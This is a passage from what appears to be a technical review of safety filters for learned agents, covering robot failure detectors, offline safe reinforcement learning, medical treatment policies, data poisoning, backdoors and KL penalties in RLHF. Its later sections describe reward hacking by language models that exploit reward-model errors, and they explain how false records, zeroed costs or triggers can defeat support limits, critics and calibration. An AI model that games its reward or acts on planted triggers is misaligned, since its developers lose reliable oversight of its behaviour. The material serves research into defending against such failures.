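UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row. With the imitating policy, the classifier alone had more failures than no filter. This is probably because the world model was trained on runs of the original policy, so its predictions were too optimistic in the less familiar situations that the imitating policy reached. The success-only filter had fewer failures than the classifier in all four rows, despite having half as much data. This is modest evidence that a support limit works better when the policy changes.

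Penalising uncertain actions instead of preventing them worked badly. The researchers trained another policy offline, subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from its reward. It failed in 63% of runs with the usual blocks and 95% with the harder ones. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, but roughly a third and a quarter of the tasks, respectively, then remained unfinished.

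### Support measures and thresholds in a simulated car

The block test can't show which states a filter misjudges, because nobody knows the correct answer for every arrangement of blocks. A computer can calculate the correct answers for a simple simulated car. Seo and colleagues trained filters on 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden region, so the filters had to recognise it from the lack of data alone. The same calibration procedure set every threshold except those in the last two rows.

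| Support measure | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty, as in UNISafe | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| Plain ensemble variance | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Density of state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |
| Epistemic uncertainty, threshold 0.3 higher | 56.1% | 1.3% | Not reported |
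| Epistemic uncertainty, threshold 0.3 lower | 3.3% | 14.8% | Not reported |

Using the density of the state alone worked worst because the world model tends to turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking one. Including the action helps because the action that led to that situation may still be unusual.

With plain ensemble variance as the filter, 94% of runs stayed safe, compared with only 77% for the density of state and action, even though both had a balanced accuracy of 93%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. The density filter's errors were mostly unsafe states that it accepted, and a single such error can end in a crash.

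Raising and lowering the threshold had very unequal effects. Lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject about twice as many safe states, while raising it by the same amount made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe ones. This effect is larger than almost any difference between the support measures, so comparing two filters means little unless both thresholds are well chosen.

### A real Jenga tower

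Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had knocked the tower over, once with each filter. The tower fell in 8% of runs with UNISafe and 82% with the classifier alone.

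The filters had different cut-offs for stepping in, which complicates the comparison. The researchers gave the classifier the stricter cut-off (0.2, compared with 0.05) to offset its inflated safety estimates, so the difference should have helped the classifier. The gap in results is far too large to be chance.

The replay is still a narrow test, with the blocks arranged the same way throughout. Recorded commands don't change when the filter moves the arm elsewhere, whereas a person or a policy would adjust. Every sequence had ended in a collapse, so the replay also can't measure how often UNISafe interrupts runs that would have succeeded.

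UNISafe has a formal guarantee only for its uncertainty threshold. In the block test, conformal calibration ensures that, with at least 95% probability, at least 95% of the steps in a new run under familiar conditions stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms, but not errors in the world model, the classifier or the critic, or the chance that the tower falls. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that each run starts in a safe, familiar state. They propose halting the robot if even the backup action is too uncertain.

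### Alarms for robots that follow instructions

Many more studies compare detectors than compare filters. A detector prevents a failure only if its alarm comes in time and a person or backup system can act on it. Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models can attempt tasks that were not in their training data, so a detector that treats everything new as a failure would often be wrong.

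*SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of such a model, using both successful and failed runs. The classifier's score is the probability that it rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. "Unseen" tasks are ones the classifier did not train on.

| Test | SAFE, better version | Best distance or density measure |
|---|---|---|
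| Simulation, seen tasks | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Simulation, unseen tasks | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| Real robot, seen tasks | 86.8% | 80.4% |
| Real robot, unseen tasks | 64.2% | 60.3% |

The 1-point gap on seen tasks in simulation is too small to favour either approach. The gaps of about 4 points on unseen tasks are also doubtful, because the results varied a lot with which tasks were unseen. On the real robot, the standard deviations were 5.9 points for *SAFE* and 4.8 for the best distance measure.

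A bigger problem with the comparison is that the distance measures also used examples of failure. Their score was the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones. The researchers adapted Xu and colleagues' logpZO, which normally learns from successes alone, to use failures in a similar way. The table therefore compares two ways of using failures and can't show what a detector gains from having them.

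Some of the other methods use no failure data and look for inconsistency in the robot's plans, for example by sampling ten actions and measuring how much they vary. On unseen tasks, these methods had the best score in two of the four simulated benchmarks, but they beat *SAFE* by less than 2 points. In the other two, *SAFE* beat the best of them by 8 and 11 points. Sampling ten actions also made the robot models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

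New tasks also make calibration less reliable, as changed conditions did in Xu and colleagues' tests. The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs of seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded its target in three of five benchmarks.

### Finding the moment of failure

A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and then drop it beside the bowl. *SAFE* labels every step of that run as a failure, including the good grasp. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this by comparing only the most suspicious step of a failed run with the most suspicious step of a successful one. The main part of their training loss is

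[m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run]⁺

where m is a margin. A second part encourages higher scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run than before it. When the researchers instead gave every step its run's label, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points for both of the robot models they checked.

The next table shows balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, and the real robot used π0.5. Each of the first three columns shows the best result of any method in its group, which gives groups with more methods an advantage.

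| Test | No failure data | Distance or density | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 67% / 67% | 76% / 64% | 82% / 78% | 85% / 83% |
| π0, simulated | 69% / 73% | 79% / 68% | 87% / 80% | 89% / 89% |
| π0.5, simulated | 63% / 59% | 64% / 70% | 79% / 64% | 86% / 71% |
| Real robot, cubes | Not tested | 70% / 68% | 99% / 80% | 97% / 91% |
| Real robot, kitchen | Not tested | 90% / 84% | 85% / 88% | 97% / 97% |

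The classifiers clearly beat the methods that used no failure data in most of the simulated tests. However, those methods measure the variation or consistency of planned actions, not distance from the training data. The distance and density measures again used failure data, so this study doesn't cleanly compare failure classifiers with support limits either.

Some gaps are too small to interpret. On unseen tasks with π0.5 in simulation, Hide-and-Seek led the best distance measure by about 1 point, but that measure's standard deviation was 7 points. The same measure scored only 54% on seen tasks, which also suggests a lot of noise.

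Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, address the labelling problem by estimating when each failure began. They use either the last time the robot dropped the object or the time by which most successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first. They exclude the failed run's earlier steps from training. With π0.5 in simulation, their detector scored 0.991 on the measure that *SAFE* uses, and a detector using the raw internal activity scored 0.988. That difference is negligible, but their detector had half as many false alarms.

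Detectors can also raise the alarm too early or too late. *PREFAIL* (2026) criticises out-of-distribution detectors for flagging runs as failures too early. *ActProbe* (2026), which trains a classifier on the robot's planned actions, shows a run in which *SAFE* raised no alarm until the failure itself. *ActProbe* reports a 9.0% lead over other detectors in early detection on unseen tasks.

### When examples of failure are scarce

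Some researchers try not to rely on examples of failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks for erratic plans and lack of progress on the task. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine a support measure with a check that successive plans agree. They argue that unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to predict failure, because a robot can succeed in a new situation and fail in one that looks familiar.

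Their tests on real robots, with roughly 80 runs per task, support this argument. The score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and 1 is perfect. On a block task with π0.5, the support measure scored 0.73 and the consistency check 0.95. On a drawer task with another model, the support measure scored 0.90 and the consistency check 0.83. The combination, which raises an alarm if either part does, scored 0.81 on the blocks and 0.91 on the drawer. It is the safer choice if nobody knows which kind of failure to expect, but it can add false alarms. If each part has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combination's could reach 10%. Seligmann and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a classifier trained on failures.

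Another car experiment by Seo and colleagues shows that the value of a support limit depends on how many failures the data contains. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data contained 1,000 careful runs and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The table shows the balanced accuracy of each filter's safety ratings.

| Random runs in the data | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
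|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| Classifier and uncertainty limit | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The classifier alone was no better than guessing when its training data included no random runs. With 500, the data covered enough of the dangerous region that the uncertainty limit added nothing. The dip at 100 runs suggests that results can vary by several points between training runs, but the gap with few random runs is much larger.

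Even where the gap in accuracy was large, it affected safety only near the obstacle. With 50 random runs, the classifier alone kept the car safe for 98% of about 10,000 starting positions, and the combination did so for 97%. For 181 difficult positions where the car was heading for the obstacle, the classifier's rate fell to 63% and the combination's to 82%. A test of mostly easy cases could miss the combination's advantage.

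The failures used for training also have to resemble those the robot will encounter. *Guardian* (2025) trained a vision-language model to recognise failed robot tasks. Training on simulated failures alone improved the model's results in simulation but transferred weakly to real robots. Adding failures based on real robot data improved its results on three other datasets, and accuracy kept rising as the training set grew.

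## What if the data contains unsafe or tampered behaviour?

Staying close to the data prevents harm only if the data is mostly harmless. Many logs contain crashes, speeding or poor medical decisions, and an agent that imitates such a log repeats them. An attacker can also add false records that make a dangerous action look familiar and rewarding. If the data mixes safe and unsafe behaviour but hasn't been tampered with, a critic that predicts violations can remove most of the harm. False records are harder to handle because the critic often learns from the same log.

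### A benchmark with unsafe runs

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, the usual benchmark for learning safe behaviour from mixed logs. DSRL follows the format of D4RL but records a cost as well as a reward for every step. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes DSRL's 38 datasets, which come from three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium, small robots press buttons or head for a goal among hazards, and walking or swimming robots must obey a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run along a track or in a circle and must stay inside a safe zone. MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

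In three of the speed-limit datasets, Keswani and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of runs had no violations.

DSRL scales reward so that the worst run in the log scores 0 and the best scores 1. A policy passes a task if its average normalised cost is at most 1, so whether it passes depends on the cost limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the source of the LSPC method, gives the standard limits as 20, 40 and 80 per run for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Keswani and colleagues used stricter limits of 10 and 5. The table shows their results on 26 tasks, with cost first and reward second. FISOR is from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), and FOCAL is Keswani and colleagues' method.

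| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 7.67 / 0.49 | 10.58 / 0.72 | 3.21 / 0.40 |
| BCQ with a cost penalty | 12.58 / 0.52 | 10.63 / 0.71 | 7.48 / 0.59 |
| CPQ | 11.51 / 0.05 | 5.28 / 0.32 | 0.24 / −0.06 |
| LSPC | 1.29 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 1.22 / 0.59 |
| FISOR | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.35 |

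On Safety-Gymnasium, the agent trained by plain imitation averaged about 77 units of cost per run against a limit of 10. A version of BCQ that combines its support limit with a penalty on cost did worse. CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, still exceeded the limit by a wide margin on two of the three simulators. On MetaDrive it stayed within the limit but earned less reward than the worst run in the log.

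Only FISOR and FOCAL passed all 26 tasks. FISOR's scores match those in Zheng and colleagues' paper on all 24 tasks that both papers cover, so Keswani and colleagues probably reused the published numbers instead of running FISOR again.

A method can also meet the cost limit on average even though one of its training runs exceeded it. On one car task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

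### How FISOR and FOCAL use unsafe data

Both methods train a critic to estimate the worst future violation if the agent acts as safely as it can, using a recursion much like the one in Nakamura and colleagues' filter. A step without a violation counts as −1, and a step with one counts as 25. A positive estimate means the agent can no longer avoid a violation.

The large gap between −1 and 25 offsets the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in k steps gives an estimate of

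−1 + 26 × 0.99ᵏ

This stays positive up to 324 steps ahead. If a violation counted as 1 instead of 25, the warning would come only 68 steps ahead.

Both methods use a lopsided training loss to avoid relying on estimates for unlogged actions. The loss pulls the estimate towards the lowest value among logged actions. In FOCAL, the loss weights an estimate that is too high for an action nine times as heavily as one that is too low. If two equally common actions have hazard values of 0 and 10, the estimate settles at 1, below the average of 5.

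This makes the critic cautious in states where people often behaved badly. Suppose some logged actions in a state lead straight to a violation and the others are completely safe. With FOCAL's settings, the critic rates the state as safe only if at least 73% of its logged actions were safe, although one safe action would be enough to escape.

FISOR then imitates the log selectively. The probability of an action under the new policy is proportional to

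π_β(a | s) × w(s, a)

In a state that the critic rates as safe, the weight w is 0 for actions rated as unsafe and grows with estimated reward for the rest. In an unsafe state, w is larger for less hazardous actions. If drivers in a safe state sped 80% of the time and drove moderately otherwise, and the critic rates only speeding as unsafe, the new policy always drives moderately. An action that nobody took has a probability of 0 whatever its weight, so the formula also keeps the policy within the data's support. To act, the agent samples 16 actions from this policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

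FOCAL trains a network that generates actions, and minimises one of two losses, where a is the logged action and â the generated one:

in safe states: ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â)
in unsafe states: ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â)

Q_r estimates future reward, Q_h estimates hazard, and the λ's set how far each can move the action away from the logged data. During use, FOCAL also generates 16 candidates, but it takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those the critic accepts. If the critic rejects all 16, FOCAL takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

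Choosing actions by reward favours harmful ones that the critic has missed, whereas FISOR chooses more cautiously. FOCAL limits the problem by considering only a few candidates and keeping them close to the logged actions. It also narrows their range as the estimated danger rises. On one car task, three fixed ranges gave safety costs between 1.36 and 1.63, and the adjustable range gave 0.80. The narrowest fixed range was no safer than the middle one, so staying closer to the data didn't help by itself.

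Zheng and colleagues tested which parts of FISOR matter. When they replaced the critic with one that predicts total cost, the average reward on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and cost exceeded the limit on two tasks. In another version, the policy learned nothing from states the critic rated as unsafe. Its cost exceeded the limit on five of six car tasks, while the full method stayed within the limit on all six. Unsafe runs are therefore useful if the data also includes examples of how to return to safety.

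FOCAL can also be safer than the data it learned from. Keswani and colleagues retrained it on the lowest-cost 20% of runs in three speed-limit tasks. Even these runs averaged costs of 10 to 19 against a limit of 10, but FOCAL had no violations in any task. Its reward hardly changed on one task, fell by roughly half on another, and fell by roughly two-thirds on the third.

### How often FOCAL's critic is wrong

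An appendix to the FOCAL paper compares the critic's ratings with what happened later in each run. A miss is a step rated as safe that was followed by a violation, and a false alarm is a step rated as unsafe that was not.

| Task | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on a track | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Car in a circle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Four-legged robot in a circle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | No violations | 9.2% |
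| Swimming robot with a speed limit | No violations | 20.3% |

FOCAL takes a rejected action only when the critic has rejected all 16 candidates. On the drone task, this happened in almost a third of the steps that turned out to be safe.

The miss rates may exaggerate the critic's errors. A step counts as unsafe if a violation happens at any later point, even if the agent could still have avoided it. A bad decision near the end of a run can therefore make hundreds of earlier, correct ratings count as misses.

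The appendix also shows how much unsafe behaviour a passing score allows. The error rates and the share of "safe" ratings that were correct imply that about a quarter of the four-legged robot's steps in the circle task came before a violation, yet its normalised cost was 0.76, well within the limit. For the car, the appendix implies violations in at least four of 20 runs, but the main results give a cost of 0.00, so the two figures must come from different test runs or different trained policies. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL doesn't guarantee safety in individual states.

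### Removing the unsafe runs

A simpler approach is to delete every run that exceeds the cost limit and imitate the rest. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 5. The imitating agent still broke the limit on seven. Its average cost was about 2.0, much lower than the 10.58 for imitating everything in Keswani and colleagues' test. Small errors can lead the agent away from the behaviour in the safe runs, and deleting the unsafe runs also removes examples of how to recover.

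This study also reran FISOR and got worse results than Zheng and colleagues reported. FISOR exceeded the limit on two tasks, with costs of 1.28 and 2.52. The results varied a lot between training runs, but they weaken the claim that FISOR is safe on every task.

Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, passed all eight tasks and earned an average reward of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for FISOR. It subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and penalises actions that differ from the log, without using a critic for the worst future violation. A separate algorithm repeatedly chooses among five sizes of penalty during training. Penalising cost can therefore work, even though BCQ with a penalty did poorly. The spread of O3SRL's costs on one drone task also implies a failure that its average doesn't show, with one of three training runs at about twice the allowed cost.

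*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng et al., 2025) got better results from filtered data. Its method trains a transformer to predict the next action from the situation and the remaining cost budget. It deletes the unsafe runs, then raises the budget labels of each remaining run so that they start at the limit. If the limit is 10 and a run cost 4, its label goes from 10 down to 6 instead of from 4 down to 0. When the agent later receives a budget of 10, it can draw on all the safe runs, not just the few that cost almost exactly 10. The method stayed within the cost limit on 35 of 38 tasks.

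### Limits on support and medical harm

Medical records also mix good and bad decisions. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its method, OGSRL, learned from 18,923 intensive-care stays. Every four hours, OGSRL recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Its reward is higher when a standard organ-failure score is lower.

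OGSRL sets medical limits and a support limit. The medical limits penalise blood oxygen below 92% and low urine output. The support limit, which the paper calls a guardian, labels each combination of patient state and treatment as inside or outside the data. Training then restricts the expected number of outside combinations over the whole course of treatment, counting later ones slightly less. A familiar dose is therefore unacceptable if it is likely to lead to an unfamiliar patient state.

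The researchers tested each limit separately, using a learned model of how patients respond. They also added the guardian to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers value estimates for actions that are not in the logged data.

| Policy | Guardian | Medical limits | Estimated mortality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | – | 6.32% | 73 |
| CQL | No | No | 4.86% | 93 |
| CQL | Yes | No | 5.53% | 110 |
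| Model-based | No | No | Not available | 7 |
| Model-based | No | Yes | Not available | 8 |
| Model-based | Yes | No | 2.32% | 112 |
| Model-based (OGSRL) | Yes | Yes | 1.38% | 111 |

Without the guardian, the model-based policies almost never matched the doctors' decisions and earned very little reward. Adding medical limits barely helped, probably because the model's predictions were unreliable so far from the data. With the guardian, adding these limits further reduced estimated mortality.

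The paper reports a 78% reduction, from 6.32% to 1.38%. This is an estimate from records, and no patient received OGSRL's recommendations. OGSRL agreed with the doctors about 55% of the time, so the records don't show what would have happened under many of its choices.

Such estimates can be badly wrong if the doctors knew something the records omit. Doctors tend to give high vasopressor doses to the sickest patients. If the data doesn't fully capture how sick they were, high doses look deadly, and a policy that avoids them appears to save lives. In the table, adding the guardian to CQL raised both the reward and the estimated mortality, which is another reason for doubt. *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (Luo, Pan, Watkinson and colleagues, 2024) criticises this whole field for inconsistent and possibly inconclusive measures of success.

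### A guarantee from 13 samples

OGSRL's first theorem says that the region the guardian accepts probably lies inside the true supported region. To fit this region, the program looks for the smallest one that leaves out at most a share α_c of the samples. The theorem compares α_c with a smaller share α, and the first version of the paper bounds the probability of failure by

exp(−2N²(α_c − α))

where N is the number of samples. For 95% confidence and a gap of 0.01 between the two shares, N must exceed √(ln 20 / 0.02), or 12.2, so 13 samples are enough.

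That can't be right. With 13 samples, the share outside a region can only change in steps of 7.7 percentage points, so the data can't distinguish two shares that differ by 1 point. The proof in the appendix uses Hoeffding's inequality and reaches a different bound:

exp(−2N(α_c − α)²)

This requires N to be at least ln 20 / 0.0002, or about 15,000. The theorem has the square in the wrong place, and a later result about whole courses of treatment contains the same mistake. The correction makes little difference in this study, because one sample from each of the 18,923 stays would be enough.

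The proof has a more serious gap. It shows only that the learned region is no larger than a reference region within the data, but its conclusion is that the learned region lies inside the reference region. This doesn't follow, because a small region can lie entirely outside a larger one. The argument therefore doesn't establish that the guardian accepts only supported treatments, even with 15,000 samples.

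The theorem also concerns regions defined by polynomials, whereas the experiments used a kernel-based guardian. The step from the learned model to real patients relies on an argument the paper calls heuristic. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, where the presentation slides mentioned the guarantees but gave no bound or sample size.

### False records that widen the supported region

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. In a poisoning attack, someone adds, changes or deletes training data to influence what the agent learns. This is a realistic concern when data comes from many robots, hospitals or outside suppliers.

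A support limit is vulnerable because an attacker can concentrate false records on one action. In the earlier example with three actions, action B had three trials, too few to meet the threshold of 20. Adding 17 false trials with a reward of 1.0 brings it up to the threshold and keeps its average at 1.0. Both SPIBB and the density filter would then always choose B. If B is really worth 0.22, false records making up 6% of the log reduce the value of the density filter's policy from 0.60 to 0.22.

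In a larger log, the share of false steps can be much smaller. The warehouse robot's limit requires 50 nearby examples, so 50 false steps, or 0.025% of the log, are enough to allow the robot to move at full speed on the wet floor.

Other measures of support can be even easier to fool. One false record is enough to fool a program that uses the distance to the nearest example, and ten are enough if it uses the tenth-nearest. The models in an ensemble stop disagreeing once they have all learned the same wrong prediction from the false records.

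An attacker can also tamper with the calibration data. With 99 held-out runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If the attacker adds five runs with enormous scores, the threshold becomes the 100th smallest of 104, which belongs to one of the added runs, and the filter accepts almost anything.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes an agent misbehave only when a particular signal, called a trigger, appears in its observations. An attacker adds the trigger to some of the training data and makes harmful actions look rewarding in that data. The agent learns to behave normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

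A clean log would not contain the trigger, so a support limit might block the agent's response to it. Poisoning removes this protection by adding both the trigger and the harmful response to the data.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor by changing 10% of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task, then trained agents on it with four offline algorithms. The agents performed well in normal conditions, but when the backdoor's trigger appeared, their performance fell by 47% to 65% on average, depending on the task. All four algorithms were vulnerable, and further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor.

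These tests measured reward and didn't include a separate safety critic. Whether a critic would catch an attack depends mainly on whether its labels are still correct. The next table shows the likely results for a dangerous action, assuming the critic is otherwise accurate.

| Tampering | Support limit | Critic trained on the same log |
|---|---|---|
| Raised rewards for an action that is common in the log | Permits it | Blocks it |
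| Extra dangerous runs with correct costs | Permits it | Blocks it |
| Extra dangerous runs with costs set to zero | Permits it | Permits it |
| Deleted records of violations | Permits it if enough other examples remain | Permits it |
| A trigger, with costs set to zero | Permits it when the trigger appears | Permits it when the trigger appears |
| Faked sensor readings during use | Permits it if the readings look familiar | Permits it if the readings look safe |

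Adding unsafe runs with correct costs can even improve the critic, because it gives the critic more failures to learn from. But setting the costs to zero makes both methods treat unsafe runs as safe. It also makes the filtering step in Su and colleagues' method fail, because that step uses the recorded costs to find unsafe runs.

Accurate records of violations offer some protection against false ones. FOCAL's critic averages over the outcomes of an action, counting a violation as 25 and a safe step as −1. If an action leads straight to a violation, false safe records must outnumber the accurate ones by about 25 to 1 before the critic accepts it. With 400 recorded violations, that takes about 9,900 false records. If the log contains no accurate examples of the action, a few false ones may be enough. The critic and the support limit are therefore both most vulnerable to false records where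 accurate examples are missing.

A critic can detect false costs if its labels come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate collision sensor or measured distances to obstacles. It may still miss a trigger if it uses the same camera and has never learned what that trigger hides.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited amount of tampering can't change the agent's behaviour beyond a stated bound. One common design divides the recorded runs into separate groups, trains one policy on each, and has the policies vote on every action. If a fixed rule assigns each run to a group, adding or deleting one run affects only one policy and therefore at most one vote per action.

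Suppose that 38 of 50 policies vote to brake and 12 vote to accelerate. If tampering switches r votes, braking still wins as long as

38 − r > 12 + r

so the decision survives up to 12 added or deleted runs. The attacker may do anything at all with those runs, including planting a trigger. In a log of 10,000 runs, though, 12 is only 0.12%.

The certificate also covers only tampering, not unsafe behaviour that was already in the data. If 38 of the policies vote to speed because most drivers in the data did, the certificate guarantees that the robot will keep speeding.

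Splitting the data also makes it harder for actions to meet a support threshold. An action with 200 trials easily passes a threshold of 20, but after a split into 50 groups, each policy is trained on only about four of those trials, so the action would fall below the threshold for every policy. Lowering the threshold to fit the smaller groups makes the estimates less reliable, and using fewer groups reduces the number of altered runs that the vote can withstand.

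Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for offline reinforcement learning in *COPA*. They certify single actions and also put a lower bound on the total reward of a run. Bounding the reward is harder because one changed action can lead to states where the votes are closer.

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) borrow a technique from privacy research, adding random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Their certificate ensures that performance falls by no more than half when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, compared with 0.008% for the earlier method. The certificate limits only the loss of reward, so an attack that makes the agent more dangerous without lowering its reward could stay within it.

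## Does staying near the data make language models safer?

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. This penalty is a soft support limit. It can reduce the damage from errors in the reward, but a high enough reward outweighs it. It also does nothing about harm that the earlier version already causes. Proposed fixes make the limit stricter or the reward more reliable. Separate classifiers that block harmful requests and answers deal with a different problem.

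### A price instead of a boundary

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those people compared, and training can exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual countermeasure:

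maximise average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the score for response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's responses, measured in nats. If the new model always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 100 tries, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

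As in Lim and colleagues' method, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor, here exp(r(x, y) / β), and rescales the results. Suppose the reference model almost always writes sensible answers, which the reward model scores at 0.6, but once in a million tries writes a certain kind of nonsense, which the reward model wrongly scores at 1.0. With β = 0.1, the nonsense becomes 55 times as likely relative to sensible answers but is still very rare. With β = 0.02, the factor is about 485 million, and the new model writes nonsense 99.8% of the time.

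A hard threshold of one in 10,000 would exclude the nonsense whatever its score. But a threshold on the probability of an exact response wouldn't work for text. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, even though it may be ordinary. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty discourages unusual text but almost never rules it out.

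The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small divergence from the reference model limits how much the probability of reward hacking can rise or fall, so the final probability is guaranteed to be small only if the reference model's was small.

### Mixed results for the KL penalty

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit when another language model supplied the reward. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every penalty weight tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. Models trained with weights above 0.01 still scored highly with the judge used in training, so a heavier penalty might have made a difference.

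For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a KL penalty in this kind of training, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. For example, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

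Staying close to the reference model can also preserve its faults. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made hacks rarer among the answers that passed the check. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it kept the model close to the base model's mixture of correct answers and hacks.

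### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one based on what people usually do. It ranks the actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its trusted probability. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it always picks the highest-ranked action that has any trusted probability.

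The guarantee follows from how this selection changes the probabilities. If γ(a) is the trusted probability of action a, keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and the trusted distribution has a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, then with q = 0.01 the chance is at most one in 1,000. Nobody has to specify which actions are disastrous, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which they all rank in the top 1%.

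The bound is useless if the trusted distribution is itself harmful. If 2% of trusted actions cause harm, every action in the top 1% could be harmful. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, lists two more weaknesses, one concerning repeated decisions and the other concerning ordinary actions with very good or very bad effects.

Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, each with a trusted probability of 1%. Under the trusted distribution, the disaster happens once in a million runs. A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000 runs. But if the quantilizer ranks each choice separately, it could cause the disaster in every run, because it could make each of the three choices every time.

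Large gains and losses can also cancel out in the trusted distribution. If 1% of ordinary actions lose 100 and another 1% gain 100, their average is zero, but a quantilizer with a flawed ranking could pick only the losing ones. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the good effects the ranking leaves out have an upper limit. Without such a limit, imitation or full optimisation can have a better guarantee.

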